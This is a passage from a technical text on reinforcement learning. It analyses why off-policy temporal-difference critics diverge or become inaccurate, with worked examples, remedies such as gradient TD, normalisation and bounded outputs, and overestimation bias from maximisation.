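The angle brackets denote the average product of x and Px. The equality in the first step fails with other data. In the two-state example, when each state supplies half the data, the average squared feature is 2.5. One step later it is 4, because both states lead to the state whose feature is 2. Discounting at 0.99 does not offset that increase.

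A positive definite key matrix is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If the feature were 1 in both states, every update would shrink the weight by a factor of 1 − η(1 − γ), whatever the mix. The features 1 and 2 are close to the worst choice near the 3.9% threshold.

A replay buffer mixes data from several policies π₁ to πₙ. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, split the key matrix for this case into two parts. With D_i for the visits of policy π_i to state-action pairs, and with P^π as before for one step under the target policy,

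$$\sum_i D_i(I-\gamma P^{\pi}) = \sum_i D_i(I-\gamma P^{\pi_i}) + \gamma\sum_i D_i\,(P^{\pi_i}-P^{\pi})$$

The first sum on the right is positive definite, as in on-policy training. The last sum is zero if every policy in the buffer equals the target policy, but otherwise its sign is not guaranteed. It contains only differences in the next action, so the updates can still diverge even if the buffer covers every state the target policy visits.

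### How accurate the fixed point is

Convergence is useful only if the fixed point is close to the true values. For on-policy data, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that

$$\|\Phi w^* - V\|_D \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Pi V - V\|_D$$

where ΠV is the best approximation to the true values that the features allow. At γ = 0.99, TD can lose a factor of up to 100 compared with the best fit. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, notes a sharper factor for some settings, 1/√(1 − γ²), which is only about 7.

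Kolter also showed that no such bound holds for off-policy data. His example is a chain with two states, each of which leads to either state with probability one half. The true values are 1 and 1.05, the features are 1 and 1.051, and γ is 0.99. A weight of 1 is therefore almost exactly right. The table shows how the fixed point and the average update (at η = 0.1) change as the share of data from state 1 increases.

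| Data from state 1 | Estimates at the fixed point | Distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (on-policy) | 1.00 and 1.05 | halves every 620 updates |
| 71% | 3.68 and 3.86 | halves every 94,000 updates |
| 80% | 0.94 and 0.99 | doubles every 1,500 updates |

The fixed point can be stable without being accurate, as it is at 71%, where it is badly wrong and convergence is extremely slow. Near 71.1%, A passes through zero and the error of the fixed point becomes arbitrarily large. At 80%, the fixed point is fairly accurate, but the updates move away from it.

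Least-squares TD (LSTD) avoids the stability problem by estimating A and b from the data and solving Aw = b directly. It would give the good answer at 80% and the bad one at 71%. It also needs more computation per step, which grows with the square of the number of weights in w. Kolter's remedy reweights the samples until their distribution satisfies a condition under which an error bound holds. This requires solving an optimisation problem over the sample weights, and Kolter left open how best to restrict those weights in practice.

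### The deadly triad

In their 2018 textbook, Sutton and Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* summarize the claim as "Any two are OK, but not all three". The two-state example, with updates only at state 1, is convenient for testing what each ingredient contributes.

Without function approximation, each state has its own entry in a table, and the updates are stable. The estimate for state 1 converges to γ times the estimate for state 2. But the data contain no transitions from state 2, so its estimate is never corrected. If that estimate starts at 5, the estimate for state 1 ends at 4.95 instead of 0.

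Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, which is zero, so each update shrinks the weight by 10% at state 1 and by 40% at state 2. Bootstrapping less can also prevent divergence. With n-step targets, the factor for state 1 becomes 1 + η(2γⁿ − 1), which is below 1 for n ≥ 69 when γ = 0.99. If the data contain both states equally often, n = 19 is enough.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof covers the case where the off-policy data is removed, but it guarantees convergence only for linear critics. In the same paper, they construct a nonlinear critic that diverges on on-policy data, though they describe it as somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks could behave this way. So "any two are OK" is not strictly true of all function approximators.

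Having all three ingredients does not imply divergence either. The example has all three and still converges when 3% of the updates come from state 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that each ingredient is a matter of degree. When they changed the critic to w(φ + u), where u is a second learnable number, the estimates first grew as if they would diverge, then returned to zero. The triad is best understood as the conditions under which the general guarantee fails. Whether the estimates then diverge depends on the features, the discount factor and the size of the shift.

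Baird's counterexample (1995) shows that temporal-difference updates can diverge even when the critic has enough weights to represent any values. Its textbook form has seven states and eight weights. The target policy always moves to a central state and stays there, while the data contain all seven states equally often. Rewards are again zero. Each of the six outer states has the estimate 2wᵢ + w₀, and the central state has w₇ + 2w₀.

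Suppose w₇ is 10 and every other weight is 1, so the outer estimates are 3 and the central one is 12. At γ = 0.99, each outer state has a TD error of 8.88. In one sweep over all seven states, the outer states raise the shared weight w₀ by 53.3η, while the central state lowers it by 0.24η. Because w₀ has a coefficient of 2 in the central state's estimate, the target rises as well, and the weights diverge. This happens even when the updates use exact expected values, so sampling noise is not the cause.

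### Changing the objective or the weighting

TD updates treat the target as a constant although it depends on the weights, so they are not gradient descent on any fixed error. Baird proposed gradient descent on the Bellman residual, which takes this dependence into account. In a random environment, this method requires two independent samples of the next state for every recorded state. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, add that it converges slowly.

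*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) nevertheless recommends inferring rewards from recorded behaviour by residual minimisation, with a correction for the sampling problem, rather than by bootstrapped updates. Residual minimisation does remove the instability, but Fujimoto and colleagues found that it had the lowest residuals and often the largest value errors, which is a reason to doubt that it makes a critic accurate on shifted data.

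Gradient TD descends on a different quantity, the projected Bellman error. This is the distance between the critic's estimates and the closest representable approximation to their Bellman targets. With C = ΦᵀDΦ, half its square is

$$J(w) = \tfrac12\,(b-Aw)^\top C^{-1}(b-Aw)$$

Its downhill direction is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw). Stability now depends on the matrix AᵀC⁻¹A, which is positive definite whenever A is invertible. In the two-state example this matrix is A²/C, so the sign of A no longer affects stability.

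A single sample does not give an unbiased estimate of this product of averages, so gradient TD learns a second vector u that approximates C⁻¹(b − Aw). One version, GTD2, makes two updates after every transition, where δ is the TD error, φ and φ′ are the features of the current and next state, and β is a second learning rate:

$$u \leftarrow u + \beta(\delta - \phi^\top u)\,\phi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')(\phi^\top u)$$

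According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), GTD2 and the related method TDC remain stable on off-policy data and converge to the projected Bellman fixed point. Ordinary TD has the same fixed point, so Kolter's inaccurate solutions remain. The extra vector and learning rate add little overhead, but gradient TD can also be slow. If all data come from state 2, ordinary TD shrinks the weight at a rate of A = 0.04 per unit of learning rate. The ideal gradient step shrinks it at A²/C = 0.0004, which is 100 times slower.

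*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) keeps the ordinary TD update but changes how much each state counts. The emphatic method gives every state its own share of the data plus γ times the emphasis that flows in from the states before it:

$$m = d + \gamma P^\top m$$

With equal data from both states, the emphasis is 0.5 for state 1 and 99.5 for state 2, so state 1 now accounts for 0.5% of the total, well below the 3.9% threshold. In general, the column sums of the reweighted key matrix are all positive because mᵀ(I − γP) = dᵀ. Its row sums are also positive and its off-diagonal entries are never positive, so the matrix is positive definite. The data must still contain every state that matters, because no weighting can make up for a state with no data.

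The drawback of emphatic TD is variance. The agent estimates the emphasis by multiplying a running total by γ and by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, then adding 1. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes one of them, the ratio is either 2 or 0. Twenty matching actions in a row occur about once in a million attempts, but with γ = 0.99 they contribute a product of about 860,000. The average emphasis depends on such rare events, and the variance of the emphasis grows without bound.

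### Target networks and regularisation

A target network is a copy of the critic's weights, w⁻, that stays fixed while the critic fits the targets computed from it. The agent then refreshes the copy. In the two-state example with data only from state 1, each complete fit gives w = 2γw⁻, so the weight grows by a factor of 1.98 per refresh. With 100 updates between refreshes, 1,000 updates increase the weight about 930-fold. It grows much more slowly than under ordinary TD, but it still diverges. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the same slowdown.

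Mixing in data from state 2 does not change the threshold. The factor per refresh is 0.99 × (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p), which exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds 3.9%. Kang proves more generally that using a target network with complete fits is fitted value iteration, which in each round replaces the estimates with a regression on their Bellman targets. If this process converges, it converges to the projected fixed point.

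A penalty of λ‖w‖² on the regression can make the process stable. The fit becomes

$$w = (C+\lambda I)^{-1}\left(b+\gamma\Phi^\top DP\Phi\,w^-\right)$$

With data only from state 1, each refresh multiplies the weight by 1.98/(1 + λ), which is less than 1 for λ above 0.98. The penalty does no harm here because the true weight is zero, but it does once the task has rewards.

If the rewards are −0.98 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2, the true values are 1 and 2 and the correct weight is 1. The regularised fixed point solves (A + λI)w = b, with A = b = −0.98. At λ = 2 the weight is −0.96, which has the wrong sign. Any penalty large enough to stabilise this example gives a negative weight, which is less accurate than predicting zero everywhere. Regularisation can therefore replace divergence with convergence to a poor solution, which is harder to notice than divergence.

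### Linear TD and planning in a linear model

One alternative to bootstrapping is to learn a model from the same data and plan in it. Parr et al. (2008) proved that this does not change the solution for linear models, because the TD fixed point equals the exact value function of a linear model fitted to the same features and data.

The model predicts the next feature vector and the reward by least squares:

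$$F = C^{-1}\Phi^\top DP\Phi, \qquad \hat r = C^{-1}\Phi^\top Dr$$

From features φ, the model predicts the next features Fᵀφ and the reward φᵀr̂. The policy's value in this model is φᵀw, where w satisfies w = r̂ + γFw. Multiplying both sides by C and rearranging gives Aw = b, the equation for the TD fixed point.

In the two-state example, the unstable critic corresponds to a model whose predicted features grow faster than discounting shrinks them. From state 1 alone, the model learns that the feature doubles at every step. A rollout from state 1 then predicts features of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, reaching 1,024 after ten steps, while the true sequence is 1, 2, 2, 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, value iteration in this model multiplies the weight by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 per round. Target-network updates grow at the same rate because value iteration's update, w = r̂ + γFw⁻, is the target-network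 update without a penalty.

The proof also shows that, up to sign, the Bellman residual at the fixed point is the model's reward error plus γ times its w-weighted error in predicting the next features. A large residual therefore means that the features predict the reward or the next features poorly. This is a reason to choose features for how well they predict as well as how well they fit values.

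The equivalence depends on the model and the critic using the same linear features. A model that predicts the full state, or uses a nonlinear function, can do better. In the example, a model trained on both states that represented them separately would predict that state 2 leads to itself, and planning with it would give values of zero. Any benefit from a learned model must come from differences in what it represents or how it generalises, since planning adds no information.

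### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

Overmars and colleagues looked for conditions under which ordinary off-policy TD converges without modification. They consider chains in which every transition can also occur in reverse, and a sampling process that is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves between any two states equally often in both directions. For each pair of states, they take the probability of moving forward divided by that of moving back. If these ratios differ by at most a factor c between the target chain and the sampling chain, TD converges whenever

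$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}$$

On-policy data have c = 1, which allows every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, c can be as high as about 1.22, but at γ = 0.99 it can only reach about 1.02. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so critics may also converge under larger shifts. The theorem does not apply to the two-state example because state 2 never leads back to state 1. For agents with long horizons, the guarantee covers little more than nearly on-policy data, but unlike earlier results it gives an explicit upper limit on the discount factor.

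Many proofs assume independent samples, but an agent's transitions come in sequence. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) extends a standard theorem on bounded iterates to sequential data. The extended theorem covers off-policy methods with eligibility traces, which spread each TD error back over recently visited states and can make the noise in the updates unbounded. For linear updates, it requires only the eigenvalue condition on A, whereas several earlier results required the stronger condition that A be positive definite. The paper also describes an algorithm that satisfies only the weaker condition. The existing stability conditions therefore apply to realistic data, but updates can still diverge when A is unstable.

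For control, *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports a stable variant of Q-learning with linear features. It combines a target network with truncation, which caps the estimates. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times the data. The guarantee also allows for an additional error that depends on how well the features can represent the values and that more data do not remove.

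Combining a stable off-policy critic with a learning actor remains difficult even in the linear case. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) proves the same 1/ε² rate for an actor and a critic that learn simultaneously, but without function approximation. The paper notes that gradient TD could handle the deadly triad, but gradient TD already has two coupled sets of weights. The actor adds a third, and it is still unknown whether the proof extends to all three.

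## Divergence in neural-network critics

The stability conditions for linear critics assume that features stay fixed during training, but a neural network's features change as it learns. Each gradient step changes the weights in all layers, which also changes how a correction at one state-action pair affects the value estimates at others. A linear analysis therefore describes the network at one moment of training, and its result may no longer hold a few thousand updates later.

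As with linear critics, estimates that stay finite can still be inaccurate, so the two questions need separate evidence.

### How an update at one input moves other estimates

The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly an update at one input moves a network's estimate at another. For a critic f with weights θ, it is the inner product of two gradients:

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

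Here x and x' are state-action pairs. If a small gradient step raises the estimate at x by some amount, the estimate at x' changes by k(x, x')/k(x, x) times that amount. For a linear critic, the gradient is the feature vector, so the kernel k stays fixed during training. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, k(1, 1) is 1 and k(1, 2) is 2, so raising the estimate for state 1 by 0.1 raises the estimate for state 2 by 0.2. In a neural network, training changes these ratios as well as the estimates.

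Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, used the kernel to analyse Q-learning on a fixed dataset. Let X be the recorded state-action pairs. Let X* be the pairs that supply the targets, each of which combines a recorded next state with the action that the critic rates highest there. The vector u holds the gaps between estimates and targets:

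$$u = f(X) - \left(r + \gamma f(X^*)\right)$$

Write G(X, X) for the table of kernel values among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) for the values between the target pairs and the recorded ones. A gradient step with a small learning rate η changes the estimates at X by −ηG(X, X)u and those at X* by −ηG(X*, X)u. Subtracting the discounted change in the targets from the change in the estimates gives

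$$u_{t+1} = (I+\eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

With a single transition, A is γk(x*, x) − k(x, x). If A is positive, an update moves the target further than the estimate. This widens the gap between them and makes the next update larger, a feedback loop that Yue and colleagues call self-excitation. In the two-state example with updates only at state 1, A is 2γ − 1, the same quantity that determined stability in the linear analysis.

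With many transitions, the largest eigenvalue of A replaces that number. Yue and colleagues call this eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). If SEEM is positive, some combination of the gaps grows with every update. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all the gaps shrink.

A plot of the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network helps explain why a network might have such strong couplings. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Raising the estimate at the point (0.1, 0.2) raised the estimate at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. Far from the origin, a ReLU network is close to a linear function, so its gradients with respect to its weights grow with the size of the input. If the target for (0.1, 0.2) were computed from the estimate at (4, 4) with γ = 0.99, raising the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) by 0.1 would raise its target by about 0.45.

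Q-learning tends to use such inputs in its targets because it takes the action with the highest estimate. In diverging runs, the highest-rated actions moved to the edge of the permitted range and stayed there. The critic was then trained on targets computed from its own estimates for extreme actions, and each update pushed those estimates higher.

### Predicted growth and the collapse at step 605

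The equation for u covers a single step. To make a long-run prediction, Yue and colleagues assume that the highest-rated actions eventually stop changing and that the kernel eventually changes only in scale, not direction. Theory normally guarantees a constant kernel only for infinitely wide networks, but they observed both conditions in three-layer critics of ordinary width on standard offline datasets for simulated robots. They could not explain why training settles in this way.

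Under these assumptions, a critic with L layers and a positive largest eigenvalue λ diverges. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the gaps grow as

$$\|u_t\| \;\sim\; \frac{1}{(1-C'\lambda\eta t)^{L/(2L-2)}}$$

where C' is a constant. An unstable linear critic grows exponentially and never reaches infinity, but this expression does so at a finite step. In a two-layer network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies both the estimates and the kernel by four. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the estimates themselves, so it keeps rising as they grow.

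Adam, the optimiser that most agents use, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the steps stay roughly the same length however large the gaps become. The norm of the weights then grows linearly with training time t, and the gaps grow as t^L in a network with L layers. With three layers, doubling the training time multiplies the gaps by eight. Yue and colleagues observed this cubic growth in their runs.

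They also tested the prediction for SGD with a two-layer critic, where the inverse of the gaps should fall in a straight line. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network collapsed at that step, when its estimates and weights were no longer valid numbers. On the fitted line, the gaps grow only from about 4.5 to 6.6 over those 50 steps. An exponential curve through the same two values would have reached just 15 by step 605. The result is good evidence for the faster form of growth, but it comes from one illustrated run with an optimiser that few agents use.

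In further runs with different discount factors, a positive SEEM coincided with estimates that eventually passed one million. Within a run, SEEM and the estimates rose at almost the same time, so the measure may give little advance warning of divergence.

### Layer normalisation and what the analysis leaves out

Layer normalisation rescales the activations in a layer, separately for each input, to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so inputs far from the data no longer produce larger activations than inputs near the data. When Yue and colleagues repeated their plot with layer normalisation, the coupling was strongest at the updated point and faded with distance. Layer normalisation thus shrinks the entries of G(X*, X) for extreme actions, which lowers the largest eigenvalue of A.

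On a dataset for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the value estimates stable. Critics trained with weight decay or dropout behaved much like the unregularised critic. Keeping the actor close to the recorded actions also lowered SEEM, but it limited how far the policy could depart from the recorded behaviour.

Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the transitions, it raised the total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300 for CQL, an offline method that lowers estimates for unrecorded actions. Normalisation made little difference with the full datasets. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a small dataset contains fewer transitions that could correct the estimates at X*.

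The analysis leaves out target networks, policy constraints and online learning, where new transitions keep changing the direction of the kernel. Yue and colleagues found that, on two online tasks, soft actor-critic with layer normalisation and no target network performed as well as the usual version, which has a slowly updated target network. This result is encouraging, but it does not extend the theorem to changing policies. Layer normalisation restricts the features that enter the last layer, but the weights of that layer can still grow, so the estimates have no upper limit.

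### Soft divergence in deep Q-networks

van Hasselt and colleagues looked for divergence in deep Q-networks that learned online. They trained agents on 57 Atari games with 336 settings and three repetitions of each, which makes more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames. The settings varied the kind of target, the number of reward steps before bootstrapping, the size of the network, and how strongly replay favoured transitions with large TD errors. Because they clipped the rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 100 in size. They defined soft divergence as any estimate beyond that limit.

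No run produced an invalid number. Estimates often rose above a million but typically fell back below 100. Ordinary Q-learning, which computes its targets with the network it is training, exceeded the limit in 61% of runs. The share fell to 33% when an older copy of the network chose the next action and the current network evaluated it. It was lowest, at about 10%, in double Q-learning, where the current network chose the action and the older copy evaluated it, so the current update could not directly change the target.

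Soft divergence in ordinary Q-learning fell from 94% of runs with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. Stronger prioritisation, which moves the training data further from what the policy visits, raised the rate from 52% to 77% for ordinary Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. The rate for ordinary Q-learning also rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones, although van Hasselt's team had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can better distinguish between states.

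These results are compatible with the collapse at step 605. The Atari agents used Adam, for which the theory predicts polynomial growth. They also kept collecting data, so trying an overrated action produced transitions that can correct the estimate. Both explanations are plausible, but the Atari study did not test them separately.

The threshold of 100 is also lenient. Attainable values are usually much smaller, so a critic can be wrong by dozens of points without exceeding it. Agents generally played worse in settings with soft divergence, but some with estimates near 1,000 played reasonably well, apparently because the errors did not change the ranking of the actions.

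### Good features under a mild shift

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested whether good enough features would make bootstrapping on shifted data harmless. They froze the last hidden layer of a fully trained critic and fitted a linear critic on top. The features came from the same task and could represent the target policy's values. Each dataset combined a million transitions from the target policy with transitions from random or weaker policies. They even chose the regularisation strength in hindsight, which is impossible in a real offline problem.

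The table gives the root mean squared value error of least-squares TD. The average true value was about 321 for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 337 for Walker2d.

| Training data | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| plus 0.5 million random transitions | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| plus 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| plus 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Every row uses the same amount of data from the target policy, so the added data made the results worse. Fitted Q-evaluation was much less stable. With equal amounts of data from the target policy and a weaker one, its error exceeded 1,000 in nine of 24 combinations of task and weaker policy. The error was smaller than the difference in value between the two policies in only five of the 24, so the critic could rarely have been used to identify the better policy.

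Wang and colleagues also showed that fitted Q-evaluation is safe if, in every direction of feature space, the average squared feature one step ahead is less than 1/γ² times the average in the data. At γ = 0.99, it can be only about 2% larger. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though the experiments suggest that the stable range is narrow for fixed features. A network that keeps adapting its features may do better, as fitted Q-evaluation did in the humanoid tests by Fujimoto and colleagues.

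### Many updates per environment step

A high update-to-data ratio gets more learning out of each environment step, but it also repeats bootstrapping on the same limited data. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) isolated this effect on a simple control task. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues collected 1,000 random transitions and trained soft actor-critic on them for 25,000 to 100,000 updates before normal training began. The value estimates started out reasonable and then grew enormously, even for the recorded state-action pairs. With more of these initial updates, the estimates were larger and the agent took longer to start learning.

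Nikishin et al. (2022) had attributed such failures to overfitting of early experience. Hussing and colleagues object that an overfitted critic should at least be correct on the data it has seen. They suspect that overestimated values for unrecorded actions trigger large gradients, which Adam's momentum then amplifies. Forcing the actor to stay near the recorded actions made the divergence much smaller but did not remove it, so unfamiliar actions are probably only part of the cause. (Voelcker and colleagues later tackled that part with model-generated data.)

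Their remedy divides the critic's last hidden features by their length:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = w\cdot\frac{\phi(s,a)}{\|\phi(s,a)\|}$$

The estimate can't exceed the length of w, so only the last layer sets the scale of the values. This removed the divergence in the test with 1,000 transitions and gave estimates of about the right size. On 15 control tasks, the method did as well with 8 updates per step as soft actor-critic with periodic network resets did with 32. At 32 updates, its performance dropped slightly. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the drop, so the critic was not the only source of trouble. On one hopping task, a single critic did better than the usual minimum of two, which suggests that the minimum underestimated the values there.

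Larger critics are more prone to divergence, so the update-to-data ratio alone is a poor guide to the risk. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained soft actor-critic with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation. They stopped any run whose critic loss passed 10⁸ or whose average absolute estimate passed 10⁶. On Walker2d with four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs passed one of these limits within 80,000 environment steps, and in 30 of the other 33 the estimates were still rising. With 256 units and a smaller batch, none of 24 runs passed either limit within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step, while all ten runs with the larger critic did.

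The growth curves resemble the prediction for Adam. In all 72 stopped runs that Bu and colleagues examined, the logarithm of the estimates rose more and more slowly, so growth was slower than exponential. This agreement is only suggestive, because the agents' policies were changing and the theory does not cover that case. Growth up to step 15,000 predicted which runs would fail sooner, with a concordance of 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant (0.5 is chance). At that step, the estimates in the failing runs were typically still less than a hundredth of their final level.

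Bu and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents that differed only in layer normalisation. The criterion stopped 17 of the plain critics and none of the normalised ones. In the 15 pairs where neither was stopped, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without. This comparison favours the plain critic because it leaves out every seed on which that critic was stopped, and 80,000 steps is early in training for this task. It still shows that a normalised critic can be stable without producing a better policy. A plain critic can also deteriorate without meeting the stopping criterion. One run on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, never met it in 200,000 steps, yet its estimates passed 1,000 and its return ended below half of its earlier best.

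If off-policy bootstrapping causes most of the instability, normalisation should matter less for an agent that trains on data from its current policy. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that normalisation improved the performance of its on-policy method in most environments, but was less critical than for off-policy critics.

### Bounded outputs and classification losses

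A critic can also limit its output. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, all true values lie between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so any estimate outside this range must be wrong.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, applied such a limit to critics that help train language models. The critic reads a partly written answer to a mathematical problem and estimates the final reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An ordinary linear output z often left this range. They replaced it with

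$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\right)$$

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible final rewards. In a test on 1,460 problems that the initial model could already solve, training was unstable with the linear output. With the bounded output, the reward approached 1. On a set of about 40,000 problems, removing the bound slowed learning.

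The limit is tight in this case because each answer receives a single undiscounted reward. For a robot that receives a reward of up to 1 per step, with γ = 0.99, the same construction would allow any estimate up to 100, even for a state whose true value is 5.

Categorical critics can only produce value estimates within a fixed range. *Start Classifying* (2026) describes the method of Farebrother et al. (2024), which divides this range into bins with centres z_i. The network outputs a probability p_i for each bin, and the value estimate is the weighted average Σ p_i z_i, which cannot leave the range. Training converts each numerical target into a distribution q over the bins, often with Gaussian weights around the target, and minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q_i log p_i. However, the designer has to choose the range in advance, and if it ends at 100, the critic will always underestimate a state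 worth 120.

Cross-entropy also limits the size of the updates. With a squared loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so an error of 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as an error of 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each logit is p_i − q_i, which always lies between −1 and 1. *XQC* (2025) proves that these gradients are bounded. Under further assumptions, it also bounds the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. The condition number has no such bound for squared error. Cross-entropy should therefore weaken self-excitation, because a widening gap no longer produces ever larger gradients.

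Recent critics often combine several of these measures. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SimbaV2, which keeps the features and the weights of its linear layers at unit length, uses a categorical critic, and rescales the rewards with running statistics. Fixing the length of the weights limits the growth that layer normalisation still allows, although SimbaV2 also learns separate scaling factors. A good result for such a combination can't show which part was responsible.

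Classification losses may improve the policy for a reason unrelated to divergence. In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove that a small mean absolute error limits the loss in the policy's performance better than a small mean squared error does. They also show that cross-entropy losses correspond more closely to the absolute error. In their experiments with linear critics, algorithms with cross-entropy losses could outperform those with squared loss. It is unclear how much of the gain in neural critics comes from this effect.

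### Finite estimates that are still wrong

Bootstrapping can spread errors widely even when training converges and there is no distribution shift. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that moves at random through rooms separated by walls. The true value can jump at a wall, but a network tends to smooth the jump. Monte Carlo regression produced errors only near the walls. TD learning on the same data spread them much further and overestimated the value of an entire room from which the agent could never reach a reward.

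They explain this with a chain of states 0, 1, 2 and so on, where all true values are zero but the critic's estimate for state 0 is stuck at α. From every other state, the agent moves away from state 0 with probability p and towards it otherwise. For p below one half, TD settles on the estimate αρˢ in state s, where ρ is the smaller solution of

$$p\gamma\rho^2 - \rho + (1-p)\gamma = 0$$

With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.956, so 64% of the error remains ten states away. At γ = 0.9, about 5% remains. The estimates never exceed α, so limiting the output would have no effect as long as α is within the permitted range.

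Some forms of normalisation can make a critic less accurate. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compares the two modes when the critic is used to update the actor. In training mode, the bias of the critic's estimates had a much higher mean and variance, and performance was worse. Evaluation mode was stable and outperformed the critic without batch normalisation, though it did poorly on one task with a small replay buffer.

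Qi and colleagues found that explained variance, a common measure of fit, can hide such errors. When they trained a bounded critic on partly bootstrapped targets, its explained variance quickly approached 100%, but the language model's training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, so the critic could match them without predicting the final reward. When they trained the critic on the observed rewards instead, the language model's training became more stable and converged faster. Explained variance, now also measured against the observed rewards, was no longer misleadingly close to 100%.

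## Overestimation from choosing the highest estimate

A critic can be right on average and still overestimate the value of the actions an agent chooses. When the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose error is positive, and bootstrapping carries that error into the estimates for earlier states.

### Zero-mean errors and the maximum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect for Q-learning. Suppose that each estimate is the true value plus an error ε_a with a mean of zero. The target takes the maximum over actions, and

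$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\left(Q(s',a)+\varepsilon_a\right)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a Q(s',a)$$

For example, let a state have ten equally good actions whose errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten errors is 1.54 on average, so the target is 1.54γ too high. If this happens at every bootstrapped step, the critic's average overestimation b satisfies

$$b = \gamma\,(b+1.54), \qquad b = \frac{1.54\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

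At γ = 0.99, b is about 152. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true value could exceed 100.

Thrun and Schwartz assumed uniform errors between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the bias is then γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) per update. For ten actions and errors with a standard deviation of 1, this is 1.42γ, so the shape of the distribution matters little here. The gaps between the true values matter more. With two equally good actions and normal errors of the same standard deviation, the maximum is 0.56 too high on average, but if one action is better by two standard deviations, the bias is only 0.05. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements lead to similar places, and a smaller one in games with few good moves.

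The calculation also assumes that the errors of different actions in the same state are independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times as large, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Perfectly correlated errors raise or lower all estimates together and cause no selection bias, although the shared error remains. Negative correlation makes the bias larger. A neural critic uses most of the same weights to estimate the value of each action, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that errors are generally dependent and that the effect on overestimation is hard to quantify. The figure of 152 is best read as an illustration of how strongly a long horizon multiplies a small bias.

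They also tested a simulated robot with five actions and a reward of 1 at the goal. Their best function approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98. A less successful approximator often produced estimates that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

More data for every action reduce the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound for a simple task with k actions, where rewards have a standard deviation of σ. After n episodes of sufficiently exploratory Q-learning, the expected overestimation is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Halving it takes about four times as many episodes. Extra actions increase it because each gets fewer visits and the maximum has more candidates. (A planner that scores thousands of action sequences has many more.)

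An actor-critic agent does not compute a maximum, but its actor moves towards higher estimates. In the paper that measured DDPG's overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can be enough. They compare two small policy updates of equal size. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to π_critic, and the other follows the gradient of the true value and leads to π_true. Averaged over states,

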